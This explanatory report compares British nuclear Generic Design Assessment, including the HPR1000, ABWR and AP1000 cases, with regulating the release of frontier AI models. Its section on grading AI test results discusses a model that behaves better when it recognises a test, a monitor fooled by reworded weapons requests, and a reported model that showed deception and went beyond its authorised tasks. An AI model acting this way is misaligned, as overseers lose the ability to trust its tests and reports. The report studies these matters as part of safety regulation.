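# Approving Frontier AI Models Before Release: What Nuclear Reactor Design Assessment Offers as a Model

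## How a reactor design is assessed and how an AI model is released

Generic Design Assessment (GDA) is a voluntary process in which British regulators examine the design of a nuclear power station separately from any application to build it at a particular site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges the safety and security of the design, and the Environment Agency judges its environmental effects. The organisation that asks for the assessment, usually the reactor vendor, is called the Requesting Party. If the design passes a full assessment, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC), a statement that a company could build and operate a power station of that design safely and securely on a suitable site.

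Developers of frontier AI models, the general-purpose systems at or near the current limit of capability, face a similar decision when they judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed that a regulator take part in that decision. GDA is a possible precedent because it settles questions about a design once, before it is used in many places. How well it fits depends on what the nuclear process does in practice and on what an AI developer releases.

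### Why Britain separated the design from the site

GDA grew out of a complaint that planning consent for nuclear stations took too long. *The Energy Challenge*, the Department of Trade and Industry's report on the British government's 2006 energy review, states that Sizewell B, the country's newest nuclear station, had taken 73 months to secure consent. The public inquiry lasted 340 days, of which 30 were spent on local issues. Much of the rest went on national questions that would come up again in much the same form at the next site. Potential developers told the department that they would not consider investing unless government dealt with such questions before an inquiry opened.

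The department proposed to reform planning and asked the nuclear inspectorate to devise a process it called pre-licensing. The inspectorate would assess a standard design before a developer had committed large sums to planning and construction. A developer who kept to that design could be confident of getting a site licence without expensive modifications. The Sizewell figures measure planning delay, which assessing the reactor could only partly fix, so they are weaker evidence for pre-licensing than for planning reform.

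The better argument for assessing a design early is that designers can alter a plant far more easily while it is a proposal than after construction has begun or manufacturers have made expensive components, as ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) points out. Once the regulator has answered a question about the design independently of any site, it also need not answer it again for the next station built to the same design.

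That saving from repetition has been slow to appear. Four designs entered the first round in 2007, but vendors withdrew two part-way. By 2022, four designs in total had completed the process. Only one, the EPR from the French companies EDF and AREVA, had led to construction by September 2024, according to *(ONR) Regulatory Requirements to support new nuclear build*, an overview for academics by Exley (2024), who was then running two of ONR's assessments. Even for Sizewell C, which repeats the EPR design of Hinkley Point C, Exley considered Hinkley's safety report more relevant than the generic report from GDA.

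### Three steps and an indicative four years

To start a GDA, the vendor applies to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. If the design fits national policy, a minister asks the regulators to assess it. In September 2026, for example, the department directed them to begin assessing the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor from the company X-energy, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026). The Environment Agency's guidance for vendors, *New nuclear power plants*, describes the choice of designs as a strategic matter outside the regulators' responsibility. However, the regulators decide whether to undertake and continue an assessment, and they begin only once the vendor has agreed to pay their costs.

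Step 1, initiation, takes about 12 months. ONR and the vendor agree what the assessment will cover and when each document will arrive. The vendor compares its existing documents with British expectations, lists the gaps and proposes how to close them. ONR wants the design to be mature enough that its inspectors do not end up helping to design the reactor they are assessing.

In this step, the vendor also defines the generic site envelope, which is the range of site conditions within which the assessment will hold. These conditions include earthquakes, extreme weather and the number of people living nearby. ONR prefers an envelope wide enough to cover several potential sites. A vendor may use the characteristics of one real site instead, but ONR would then have to revisit its conclusions before anyone could rely on them at other sites.

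Step 2, fundamental assessment, takes about another 12 months. Inspectors look for "showstoppers", flaws in the basic design, the safety claims or the methods of analysis that might rule the reactor out. Step 3, detailed assessment, takes about 24 months. Inspectors check whether the engineering and calculations support the vendor's claims. A full assessment normally covers 22 technical topics, from the fuel and core to human factors and decommissioning.

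Between steps, the vendor reviews its own readiness, and then ONR does its own review. No topic moves ahead until work on every topic is satisfactory. Throughout, the regulators ask the vendor graded questions. The vendor freezes the design at an agreed date and controls any later changes. It must also run a public website with its main documents and respond to relevant comments. The regulators publish their more serious concerns and their assessment reports.

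These durations assume that good documents arrive on time, and a design that keeps changing will take longer to assess. The durations may soon be out of date, because the regulators announced in May 2026, in ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, that they were working towards assessment within two years.

A vendor can stop after Step 2 with a GDA statement, which sets out ONR's position so far and the gaps that remain. After a full Step 3, ONR has three choices:

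- It can issue a DAC.
- It can issue an interim DAC, which lists "GDA issues": problems that are significant but resolvable, and that must be closed before ONR will consider permitting safety-related construction. ONR takes this course only if the vendor has a credible plan for each one.
- It can refuse, if it finds a significant and unacceptable shortfall. The vendor may do more work and try again.

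A DAC or interim DAC also comes with Assessment Findings, which are matters that ONR leaves for the future site operator to resolve. Some depend on the site or the operator's choices, and others depend on equipment that nobody has yet designed in detail. The Environment Agency reaches its own decision in parallel and issues a Statement of Design Acceptability.

### What a DAC is worth

A DAC lasts ten years, and British operators must review the safety of their existing plants at the same interval. If new information emerges before then, such as a change to the design or to a technical standard, ONR must consider whether the DAC is still valid. To renew it, the vendor must review its safety and security arguments again, and may have to make design improvements that have become reasonable since the first assessment.

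The document is not legally binding. An operator can apply for a site licence for a reactor that has never been through GDA, and a DAC does not give a vendor the right to build anything. Exley said bluntly that ONR does not license designs. It licenses a particular company to carry out particular activities on an identified site, under 36 standard conditions. Those conditions let ONR set hold points, which are stages the company cannot go beyond without ONR's agreement. The first major hold point usually comes before the first safety-related concrete is poured, and ONR lifts it after assessing a site-specific safety report. Others come before commissioning and before operation.

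The vendor benefits from GDA because it reduces later work. ONR undertakes not to reassess at the site stage what it has assessed in GDA, unless somebody changes it. Exley estimated that ONR could permit the first nuclear concrete shortly after the site licence if the design had been through a full GDA, but would need much longer if it had not.

Generic Design Assessment (GDA) produces an expert opinion, which carries weight because the regulator giving it has binding powers and will assess the same reactor again later. A government that copied only GDA for AI would get an expert opinion on each model but lack the binding powers that give the opinion weight.

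### The argument that the inspectors examine

There is no finished plant to inspect during GDA, so ONR assesses a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ONR expects the case to link claims clearly to arguments and arguments to evidence. A vendor might claim that the reactor will shut down safely if the site loses power. The argument would be that two independent systems can each shut it down safely, and the evidence would be drawings, calculations and test results for both. The vendor writes a generic version, which the future operator develops into a case for its own site. Because the operator is legally responsible for safety, ONR tells vendors to write with the operator's duties in mind, "rather than as a means to satisfy ONR".

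The case must meet a standard called ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". The standard rests on the principle, stated in the British government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, that those who create risks are responsible for managing them. A safety measure counts as reasonably practicable unless the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The standard sets a goal and lets the designer choose how to meet it. A vendor whose reactor already satisfies a foreign regulator will therefore usually have to write a new justification for Britain, showing that no further improvement is reasonably practicable.

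ONR does not apply ALARP to security. A saboteur plans, and ONR does not think the risk of deliberate acts can be estimated numerically in the way that the risk of many equipment failures can. Instead, the government defines the threat and the vendor has to design against it.

Inspectors review the highest-level claims and arguments in the case broadly, then examine a sample in depth. Most of the sample comes from areas where a weakness would be very serious, and some comes from less significant areas or from places where the risks look least well controlled. ONR may also commission its own calculations to check the vendor's. The aim is to find out whether the case has general weaknesses, so a bad result in one area casts doubt on the areas that inspectors did not examine. A good result is less conclusive because it supports the unexamined areas only to the extent that the vendor produced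 them with the same discipline. ONR therefore also inspects the vendor's quality control.

It is unclear how well safety cases work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that some critics think safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and to review. The paper finds little empirical evidence on whether they work, though most practitioners believe in the method. ONR has had its own doubts about the paperwork, and in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) it announced guidance meant to restore the safety case as a practical tool for managing risk. ONR is also revising the principles its inspectors use to judge safety cases, with a final version due in December 2026 (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

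### How a frontier model reaches its users

A frontier model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to input. Training sets these weights. Before the public uses the model, the developer adds a good deal of other software and instructions, much of which it can change in an afternoon.

| Stage | What happens | Does it alter the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
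| Pre-training | The developer trains a neural network to predict text, and often other data, from an enormous collection | Yes, it creates them |
| Fine-tuning | Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, work through problems and decline some requests | Yes |
| Testing | Staff and outside experts measure what the model can do and try to make it misbehave | No, but a bad result may lead to more fine-tuning |
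| Safeguards | The developer trains in refusals, filters requests and answers, and monitors accounts for misuse | Trained refusals do; filters and monitoring do not |
| System prompt | The developer writes standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation | No |
| Scaffolding | Programmers connect the model to tools, memory and software that calls it repeatedly | No |
| Staged release | Access widens, typically from staff to selected testers or customers and then to the public | No |
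| Later updates | The developer revises any of the above | Only if it trains the model further or substitutes a new one |

The stages overlap, and developers often return from testing to fine-tuning several times. Many developers release a model by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting customers use it through an app or an API (an interface through which other companies' software can send it requests). Others publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers can withdraw a model or add a filter overnight if they run it themselves, but they cannot recall copies of weights they have published.

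GDA was created to review reactor designs early, while changes cost little, but this rationale carries over poorly to AI. A reactor vendor can have its most important ideas examined before construction starts. An AI developer can describe its plans in advance, but nobody can test what a model can do until the developer has paid for much of its training. Later changes, such as a new system prompt or further fine-tuning, are cheap by comparison, even after release. A regulator might still want to see the plan for a large training run, and Buhl and colleagues think safety cases could inform the decision to begin one.

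Their main example is the decision to deploy. A safety case has four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. They sketch a case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, pre-trained on web text with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and fine-tuned on human feedback. Anyone with a free account can use it through an API, while a second AI system watches for misuse and alerts staff. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The case uses an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because tests show that it falls short of certain dangerous capabilities.

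A reactor engineer would find a number of that kind familiar, but it may go beyond what anyone can know. The dangers that Buhl and colleagues list include cyber-attacks and help with biological weapons. Both involve adversaries who plan, and ONR does not use numerical risk estimates for such adversaries. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

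Its treatment of change is more useful. The imaginary developer allows one margin for a year of expected improvement from better scaffolding and prompting, and another for additional training, with a threshold of 10% of the original training computation. It has to write a new safety case once either margin is exceeded. The approval would cover both the model and a forecast of what people will manage to do with it, and would lapse if the forecast proved wrong.

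### Design, site, vendor and operator

To apply any of this to AI, a regulator would first have to decide what corresponds to the reactor design, the site, the vendor and the operator.

The weights are the obvious candidate for the design, because they are a computer file and two parties can check that they hold the same one. But the same weights can run a chatbot or, with the right scaffolding, an agent that works unattended for hours with access to a company's files. Including the system prompt, safeguards and scaffolding in the definition would bring it closer to what users encounter, but the design would then change every few days. The choice matters more as models grow more capable. An argument that a model lacks dangerous capabilities depends mostly on the weights, provided that testers have drawn out what the model can do. Once a model has such capabilities, the developer has to argue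 that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not use them. Much of the evidence about safeguards concerns software outside the weights.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation declines to run a Generic Design Assessment on a single safety system, such as a plant's control electronics, because it cannot reach a balanced judgement without the surrounding plant and cannot qualify a component for "a range of applications". A general-purpose AI model sold through an API seems similar to such a component.

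The counterpart of the site would be the setting in which people use the model. Buhl and colleagues treat who has access, and in what ways, as the key elements of this setting. They expect it often to be very broad, with many users free to attempt whatever they like. An envelope for a model could allow access only through the developer's servers, with named tools and with monitoring switched on. However, a reactor's envelope describes earthquakes, floods and populations, which specialists can measure before construction. An AI envelope would also have to describe what users intend and what other software they will connect to the model next year.

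The vendor seems to be the company that trained the model, but the vendor is harder to identify when a different company fine-tunes published weights. The original developer knows the training data and wrote the safety case, if there is one, but it has not tested the new weights.

The nuclear operator is even harder to match with an AI counterpart. A reactor vendor can leave questions open at the end of GDA because they will pass to a licensed company that ONR has judged capable of running the plant. A developer that serves a model from its own computers is both vendor and operator, so no independent party takes over the open questions. A hospital or bank that builds a product on the developer's API controls the model's instructions and tools but cannot examine its weights. If the developer has published the weights, the operator is anyone who has downloaded them and has a computer powerful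 enough to run them.

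## The UK HPR1000 assessment: how regulators grade the problems they find

The UK HPR1000 is a pressurised water reactor of Chinese design, which its backers proposed to build at Bradwell-on-Sea in Essex. ONR and the Environment Agency began its GDA in January 2017 and, according to the UK government, accepted the design in February 2022. The Requesting Party consisted of China General Nuclear Power Corporation, the French utility EDF, and General Nuclear International. These three companies set up a British firm, General Nuclear System (GNS), to run the assessment for them.

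The regulators used an older version of the process, with four steps instead of today's three. Step 4 was the detailed assessment. It took 23 months and accounted for most of the work, as the figures in ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) show:

| | Whole assessment | Step 4 alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulatory Queries | 1,681 | 1,098 |
| Regulatory Observations | 56 | 26 |
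| Regulatory Issues | 0 | 0 |
| Technical meetings | over 900 | 656 |

The counts of questions are ONR's own. Including the Environment Agency's, the vendor had to answer 1,774 Queries and 60 Observations.

During Step 4, GNS submitted more than 3,400 documents, or nearly 150 a month, and a team of over 40 specialist inspectors examined a sample of them. Where ONR lacked staff or specialist tools, it hired outside experts to advise it, under 26 contracts worth about £9.3 million, at the vendor's expense. ONR still made the decisions itself. By the end, the vendor had added 95 modifications to the design reference, the list of documents that defines the design under assessment. ONR had also listed 243 Assessment Findings for a future operator to resolve.

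### Three grades of question

A Regulatory Query is a request for clarification or more information and does not imply that anything is wrong. An inspector raises a Regulatory Observation after finding a potential shortfall that the vendor must do new work to resolve. A Regulatory Issue concerns a serious shortfall that could prevent the vendor from getting a DAC.

If the vendor answers a Query badly, the inspector can escalate it to an Observation or an Issue. ONR can also raise a significant shortfall as an Observation or an Issue from the start. Inspectors also use Queries to test a vendor's answer to an Observation, which is one reason there were about 30 Queries for each Observation on the UK HPR1000.

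The vendor must answer every Observation and Issue with a resolution plan. The plan sets out the work the vendor intends to do, how long it will take, and which parts of the safety case and design reference need updating. It must be detailed enough to satisfy ONR that the vendor can resolve the whole problem in that time. The vendor may later switch to a different solution if the result is acceptable.

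Much of this correspondence is public. One ONR web page lists all 60 Observations on the UK HPR1000, with the resolution plan and closure letter for each.

### One Observation, from start to finish

The first Observation on that list concerned the equipment that, in an emergency, stops the nuclear reaction and then starts cooling the core, which keeps producing a lot of heat. British practice is to have two systems for this. The main one typically runs on software. The backup, called the diverse actuation system, uses simple electronics so that one hidden software fault cannot disable both.

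ONR's *Diverse Actuation System Design Shortfalls* (November 2018) identified three problems with the backup. GNS had designed it to Class 3, the lowest of three safety classes, although international standards put such systems in Class 2. A single component failure could disable it. It also used complex programmable hardware, which might share faults with the software in the main system. The inspector cited ten of ONR's safety principles, three international standards, and the reactor designs that had already passed GDA.

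For each problem, the inspector asked GNS for a "suitable and sufficient justification". GNS decided to change the design, although it could have tried to defend it as it stood. In its *Regulatory Observation Resolution Plan RO-UKHPR1000-0001*, GNS accepted that parts of the Chinese design did not match British good practice. It promised two reports, one on what the backup had to do and one on what to build it from, and planned to close the Observation by 31 August 2019.

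GNS raised the backup to Class 2 and proposed a new platform made of simple hardware. ONR's inspector agreed with both changes, but noticed that the new platform still contained some programmable cards for monitoring and testing. The cards were not needed for safety, but the inspector was concerned that a faulty one might interfere with the parts that were.

ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Control and Instrumentation for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) describes the five Queries that followed. In reply to the first, GNS promised an analysis of how the cards could fail. The inspector found the analysis inadequate and asked again in a second Query. GNS supplied diagrams of how the cards were isolated and failure data from similar components. The other three Queries concerned the plans for developing and testing the platform. Among other things, the inspector wanted evidence that the people developing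 the backup would be independent of those developing the other control systems, because a shared team could build the same mistake into both.

ONR closed the Observation on 31 March 2021, 19 months later than GNS had planned. In ONR's *Closure of Regulatory Observation RO-UKHPR1000-0001* (2021), the inspector left one matter, whether the backup would fail safely if it lost power, for the detailed design.

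Other vendors have had trouble with the same system. In December 2024, ONR sent the American company Holtec an Observation, *Diverse Actuation System Design* (2024), about the backup in Holtec's reactor. Holtec had 15 working days to acknowledge it and another 20 to agree a resolution plan. Vendors can read earlier Observations on ONR's website, but evidently the same subjects can still come up again.

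### What a Regulatory Issue looks like

ONR raised no Regulatory Issues on the UK HPR1000, but it raised two on the UK ABWR, a boiling water reactor from Hitachi-GE. World Nuclear News' *Second regulatory issue raised with UK ABWR* reports that they came within two months of each other in 2015. One concerned Hitachi-GE's estimates of the radioactive material present during normal operation. The other concerned its probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely serious accidents are based on the chances that individual parts and people will fail.

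ONR had been worried about the analysis for some time. Hitachi-GE had at first supplied only a rough upper estimate of how often the core might be damaged, and that figure could have exceeded ONR's targets for new reactors. In August 2014, ONR raised an Observation asking for a full analysis. The first large part arrived on time that December, but the inspector found shortfalls in every technical area reviewed. ONR raised six more Observations about the details.

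In July 2015 ONR escalated the original Observation to an Issue. ONR's *UK ABWR Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2015) explains that the regulator was not confident Hitachi-GE could deliver an adequate analysis in time without further work and changes. ONR required a project plan, enough qualified staff, better quality control and a fully documented analysis.

ONR objected that nobody could yet tell how safe the reactor was, and that the vendor might not be able to find out. It had not concluded that the reactor was dangerous. A vendor can therefore receive the most serious grade for poor evidence as well as for a poor design.

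Hitachi-GE brought in more expertise and submitted the new work in stages between September 2015 and December 2016. ONR's *Assessment of the response to RI-ABWR-0002* (February 2017) recommended closing the Issue. The test for closure was whether ONR had enough information for a meaningful assessment. That assessment was still under way, and the inspector warned that it might lead to further changes in the analysis. The UK ABWR received its DAC in December 2017.

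### Problems that remain at the end

ONR normally records an open matter as an Assessment Finding only if it considers the generic safety case otherwise sufficient. Some of the UK HPR1000's 243 findings are still substantial. One concerns FirmSys, the computer platform on which GNS intended to run the reactor's main protection system. In a late Observation, ONR had asked for evidence that the makers of FirmSys had developed it to the standard required for the highest safety class. A review begun by GNS found many gaps, and GNS drew up a programme of many thousands of person-days to fill them.

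ONR closed the Observation based on the review and the programme. Yet the inspector wrote that GNS had not shown FirmSys to be suitable for the protection system, and expected more gaps to emerge. The remaining work became an Assessment Finding. ONR told the public that the vendor had "adequately addressed" all the shortfalls in its Observations. For this Observation, the vendor had given an honest account of the problem and a credible plan for solving it later.

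ONR's decision to accept a plan can reasonably be defended because ONR would have further chances to refuse if the plan failed. Nobody was about to switch on the protection system, and no operator could start safety-related construction without ONR's consent.

ONR treats a problem more strictly when it classes the problem as a GDA issue, which is attached to an interim DAC. One of the GDA issues on the AP1000, a reactor from the American vendor Westinghouse, concerned its diverse actuation system, an automatic backup that would shut the reactor down only if both of its channels agreed. Westinghouse's *Resolution Plan for GI-AP1000-C&I-01 & 02* includes an action to show that the backup would remain in service while the reactor was running, even during maintenance and testing.

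The vendor normally resolves a GDA Issue before safety-related construction, whereas the operator may deal with an Assessment Finding as late as commissioning. Choosing between the two categories takes judgement, and it is not obvious that evidence for a main protection system belongs in the more lenient one.

By 2022, ONR had not refused a DAC to any vendor that stayed in the assessment to the end. In practice, its main sanction has been delay, since a vendor with an open Issue keeps paying for an assessment it cannot complete.

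### Grading the results of AI tests

AI developers often release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. A regulator could grade the card's findings much as ONR grades problems in a reactor design.

The four findings below are invented for Buhl and colleagues' imaginary chatbot, with its inability argument and AI monitor.

| Finding | Grade | Evidence that would close it |
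| --- | --- | --- |
| The model solved 30% of a set of hacking exercises. The developer does not state how many attempts it allowed or what tools the model had. | Query | The missing details and full records of the attempts |
| Testers obtained advice on weapons by rewording their requests. The monitor, which is a copy of the same model, missed most of these conversations. | Observation | A monitor of a different design, with its detection rate against attacks that its designers had not seen |
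| The model often recognises that it is in a test, and behaves better when it does. | Observation, escalating to an Issue if the developer cannot devise better tests | Equally good results from tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use |
| Outside testers gave the model better scaffolding, and it passed the capability limit on which the safety case depends. | Issue | A new safety case that relies on safeguards, with evidence that they work |

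The faulty monitor resembles the UK HPR1000's original backup. Each is meant to catch another system's failures but may share that system's weaknesses. The developer could retrain the monitor on the conversations it missed, but an inspector should also ask whether the same trick would fool both the monitor and the model it checks.

The model that behaves better in tests than elsewhere raises the same difficulty as the UK ABWR's safety analysis. The model might be safe, but if good behaviour in a test does not predict good behaviour elsewhere, the developer's other test results lose much of their value. An Observation could therefore become an Issue without any sign that the model had harmed anyone.

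GPT-6.1 Astra also offers a real case to grade. OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026, having planned to release it in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

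The deception would merit a Regulatory Issue, because a developer that cannot trust a model's account of its own work will find it harder to check everything else. To close the Issue, OpenAI would need to define what counts as deception and set a maximum acceptable rate. It would then have to show that the model stayed below that rate in situations it had not met in training, because further training might only have taught the model to pass the known tests. Ideally, people who had not worked on the fix would run the new tests.

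Overstepping during authorised tasks is harder to grade, because the grade depends on which other controls are in place. If a model working as an agent tends to go looking in the payroll system but has no password for it, other controls may contain the shortfall, and an Observation might be enough. If the safety case relies on the model to stay within its task, the same behaviour could prevent approval and would be an Issue. The evidence for closing the Issue would include results from long tasks in which overstepping would help the model finish, and proof that the outside controls stop it when it tries.

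OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. Under ONR's approach, releasing a new version would not by itself close the Issues. An inspector would have to judge the evidence on each shortfall and publish a letter stating what remained open.

### Agreed expectations and an outside judge

Inspectors need a benchmark to grade a problem. ONR's inspector could call the UK HPR1000's backup system deficient from early documents, before GNS had worked out the details, because international standards already specified the class such a system should have. Earlier reactors had shown that vendors could meet the requirement. GNS accepted the point and went on to discuss solutions.

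An inspector of frontier models would have far less to cite, because there is no comparable set of agreed safety requirements. The table above assumes a safety case with a stated capability limit. Without a stated limit, the developer and the inspector could both accept the last finding and still disagree on whether it was an Issue, a Query or nothing at all.

Company safety frameworks supply part of what is missing. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set capability thresholds, such as being able to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The company committed to having safeguards in place before releasing a model that crossed one. An inspector could raise an Observation against a commitment this specific.

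But a company sets the expectations in its own framework and can rewrite them. The same version allowed OpenAI, under certain conditions, to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. ONR also revises its principles, but a reactor vendor cannot lower them because a competitor has built a less safe reactor.

The frameworks do much less to provide an outside judge. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, an internal advisory group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and a board committee oversaw the process. The GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that internal standards can work. OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its own tests, and it has since acknowledged, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

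Still, the nuclear cases show what self-assessment tends to miss. Hitachi-GE delivered its safety analysis on schedule but missed shortfalls that an outsider found in every area. The review of FirmSys openly reported many gaps, but it marked a requirement to detect software faults as met, beside a comment that there was no information about software. ONR's inspector found the contradiction by checking a sample of the entries marked "OK".

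The same inspector rejected GNS's argument that several nuclear plants were already using FirmSys and no problems had come to light. The inspector replied that this took too little account of how complex systems fail, particularly those that act only on demand. A protection system may go years without facing the emergency it was built for, so a clean record is little evidence of how it would perform in one. Millions of ordinary conversations likewise hardly test an AI safeguard against rare and catastrophic misuse, though developers may be tempted to cite them.

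An outside regulator would also change which problems a developer could safely leave open. The Assessment Finding on FirmSys passes to an operator who needs ONR's consent before building. If an AI company both writes the finding and decides on the release, nobody else can hold the company to it. A regulator could provide some of the enforcement found in the nuclear process by tying each finding to a stage of release. For example, it could allow release to a few hundred selected customers but withhold approval for general access until the developer had shown that the monitor worked.

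## The AP1000 reactor: a frozen design and the changes that followed

An inspector's conclusions hold only for the version of a design that the inspector examined, so GDA has rules for recording that version and controlling later changes. Regulators in Britain and the United States applied such rules to Westinghouse's AP1000, a pressurised water reactor. The British assessment took ten years, including a pause of nearly three. In Georgia, the builders of two AP1000s at the Vogtle site had to keep to a design that the US regulator had written into federal regulations.

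### What the vendor freezes

The design reference is the vendor's list of the documents that define the reactor. The vendor freezes this list on a date called the design reference point. ONR agrees the arrangements for this in Step 1 and the first design reference point in Step 2. The safety case must then exactly match the plant described in the design reference.

A second list, the Master Document Submission List, records the latest version of everything the vendor has submitted. It shows what evidence the regulators had about the reactor they assessed, which the design reference identifies. The vendor keeps the master list up to date throughout the assessment, but each step has a cut-off date for new documents. ONR cites both lists in any statement or DAC it issues.

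The vendor can still change a frozen design, to improve it or to answer the regulators' questions, but only through a change-control system. The vendor categorises each proposed change by its possible effect on safety and security. Committees oversee this process, and the vendor alerts ONR to the more significant changes. ONR then decides whether to accept them into the assessment, because a large, late change could delay or undermine it. If ONR accepts a change, the vendor updates the design reference and the two sides set a new design reference point.

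If a design changes after ONR has issued a DAC, ONR may need to reassess the parts that the change affects, "including consequential effects in other areas", but not the whole design. A heavier pump, for example, might need a stronger floor and a larger emergency generator, so specialists in civil and electrical engineering would also have to look again. This works only if the vendor can trace which parts of the plant rely on which others.

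### Sorting the changes

Westinghouse had trouble with these rules at first. ONR's *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor* (2017) reports that the company submitted a design reference in May 2010, frozen as of December 2009, but the regulators could not tell how its documents fitted together. They sent Westinghouse a six-step process for controlling changes. The next version was frozen on 16 September 2010, and it showed that the design had changed without anyone formally telling the regulators. When inspectors interviewed the company's licensing engineers and technical experts, several could not explain what the design reference was for.

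Westinghouse already classified its design changes, but largely by their cost and their effect on commitments to the American regulator, so a cheap change with serious consequences for safety could be given a low class. The company therefore added a British safety category, from 1 for the most significant changes to 4 for the least. A licensing engineer chose the category and a panel reviewed it. Changes in Categories 1 and 2 needed the regulators' agreement, while those in Categories 3 and 4 entered the design reference automatically.

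The arrangement saves a lot of work, but only if the vendor sorts the changes correctly. ONR's inspector checked the forms for 11 changes that the panel had reviewed and found no inconsistencies. Even if the panel had put one change in twenty into the wrong category, a random sample of 11 would have contained no errors 57% of the time.

### What happened during the pause

Westinghouse suspended the British assessment in December 2011, when it held an interim DAC but still had 51 GDA issues to resolve. It returned in August 2014, and ONR issued the full DAC in March 2017, according to the timeline on ONR's *AP1000* page.

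Westinghouse had changed the design in the meantime. In May 2015 it submitted a design reference with a new freeze date of 31 January 2015. This listed more than 1,500 changes in Categories 3 and 4 that the company had approved since September 2010, and 63 in the more significant Categories 1 and 2. Westinghouse later added 12 more changes in those two categories. ONR's specialists reviewed all 75, and ONR accepted the last of them in September 2016.

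There were good reasons for much of this drift. Other countries were building AP1000s, and Westinghouse was incorporating the lessons into its standard design. If it had kept the British version as it stood in 2010, a British operator would have bought a reactor with shortcomings that builders elsewhere had already corrected. ONR did not think the changes significantly affected the generic design, but it had to examine them to reach that view.

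The standards had changed too. ONR's inspectors used the 2006 edition of its safety principles for the original assessment and the 2014 edition for the remaining work. A vendor must also consider whether newer technical standards call for improvements to its design, which ONR's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment* (2017) acknowledges can be difficult after a significant pause. Events also add requirements. The Fukushima accident happened six months after the 2010 design freeze, and Westinghouse responded with several proposals, including better flood protection for the AP1000's safety batteries.

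The closing phase took almost 6,000 days of ONR staff time, about a fifth of the total for the whole GDA. Westinghouse paid around £11.5 million for it, and a further £2.47 million for outside experts. ONR broke down its effort by technical discipline, so it is not clear how much went on design drift and how much on the 51 issues.

Even with that effort, ONR ran short of time. Westinghouse had revised its 28-chapter main safety report, and ONR's specialists commented on the chapters in their own fields, but nobody at ONR reviewed the new version as a whole. The inspector accepted it as "a matter of balanced judgement", relying partly on the chapter reviews and partly on Westinghouse's quality control. Reassessing only the affected parts is efficient for a few changes, but after 1,500 changes somebody also needs to check that the parts still make sense together.

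ONR accepted some parts of the design before they had been worked out in detail. Westinghouse planned to wait until it had a British customer before doing detailed work on changes specific to Britain, but its safety report could still rely on those changes. A future operator would have to make sure that the finished plant included them. The DAC will lapse in March 2027 unless it is renewed.

### The American tiers

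The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) certifies a reactor design by making it part of federal regulations. A company applying for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation at a particular site, can then refer to the certified design instead of defending it again. Unlike a DAC, the certification binds any company that relies on it.

The NRC divides the information in a certified design into tiers, which determine who can change what:

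| Tier | Status of the information | How the operator can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tier 1 | The NRC has approved and certified it | With the NRC's approval and an exemption from the certified design |
| Tier 2 | The NRC has approved it but not certified it | Usually without asking, unless the change affects Tier 1, Tier 2* or the plant's technical specifications, or meets other criteria for a licence amendment |
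| Tier 2* | As for Tier 2, but the NRC has marked it for extra protection | With the NRC's approval, through a licence amendment |

The British categories sort each change by its likely effect on safety, while the American tiers sort the information in the design before anyone proposes a change. An American operator can therefore often look up whether it needs permission, without arguing about how much the change matters. The drawback is that even a trivial edit to protected information needs permission.

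Design changes became a heavy burden for the Vogtle operator. Before the NRC had approved the certified design, designers and customers were already collecting the changes they expected to need, according to Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan*. The NRC issued the licences for Vogtle's two new reactors in February 2012. Its *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024) records that by August 2023 it had completed reviews of 195 requests to amend them, or about one every three weeks. Of these requests, 104 also involved an exemption from Tier 1.

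### Steel bars and compressed air

One of the earliest disputes concerned steel reinforcing bars in the concrete base beneath Vogtle 3. Workers began installing them in February 2012. In March the NRC ruled that a contractor's design for the bars did not match the certified design, and installation stopped until early August, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle making good progress despite delay*.

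The NRC's *Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations Part 52 Implementation Self-Assessment* (2013) found that the operator had departed from the relevant construction code and had changed Tier 2* information without permission. It also found that parts of the Tier 2* information were ambiguous. One note allowed "an equal design, or a better design" for key structural components. NRC staff thought this covered minor deviations in dimensions, whereas the operator thought it covered more general design changes, so freezing the text had not settled which changes were allowed.

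In October 2012 the NRC amended the licence to allow stronger concrete. By then its inspectors had found another problem with the spacing of some of the bars at a South Carolina site building the same reactor. Vogtle had the same spacing problem, and neither site had poured its concrete base when World Nuclear News published *Southern and SCE&G seek concrete answers*. In January 2013 the Federal Register (2013) published notice of a proposed amendment on the spacing, followed four days later by notice of another on how to anchor the bars.

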